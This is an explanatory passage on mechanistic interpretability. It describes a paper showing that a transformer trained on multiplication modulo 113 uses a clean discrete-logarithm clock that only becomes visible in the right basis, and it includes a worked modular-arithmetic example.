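Choosing the wrong basis can hide an algorithm. Researchers found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number use nearly all the frequencies, and took this as a sign that networks multiply in a less interpretable way than they add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) trains a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 113 and argues that the earlier work used a basis suited to addition.

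Multiplication turns into addition when the numbers are written as powers of the same base. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 after removing multiples of 113. For example, 81 is 3⁴, and 7 is 3⁸, because 3⁸ is 6,561, or 58 × 113 + 7. To multiply 81 by 7, one adds the exponents and gets 3¹², or 2. Direct multiplication gives the same result, since 567 is 5 × 113 + 2. The exponents wrap around after 112, so they fit on a circle, and a network can add them with a clock.

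*The Discrete-Log Clock* analyses the network in a basis built on these exponents. In that basis the embedding is sparse and the neurons fall into clean groups by frequency, though the same weights look dense in the other basis. Anyone who had counted frequencies without knowing about the exponents would have reported that the network has no simple algorithm. For most of what language models do, researchers have no comparable mathematics to help them choose a basis, so a dense result may mean either that the model has no short procedure or that they haven't yet found the right basis.
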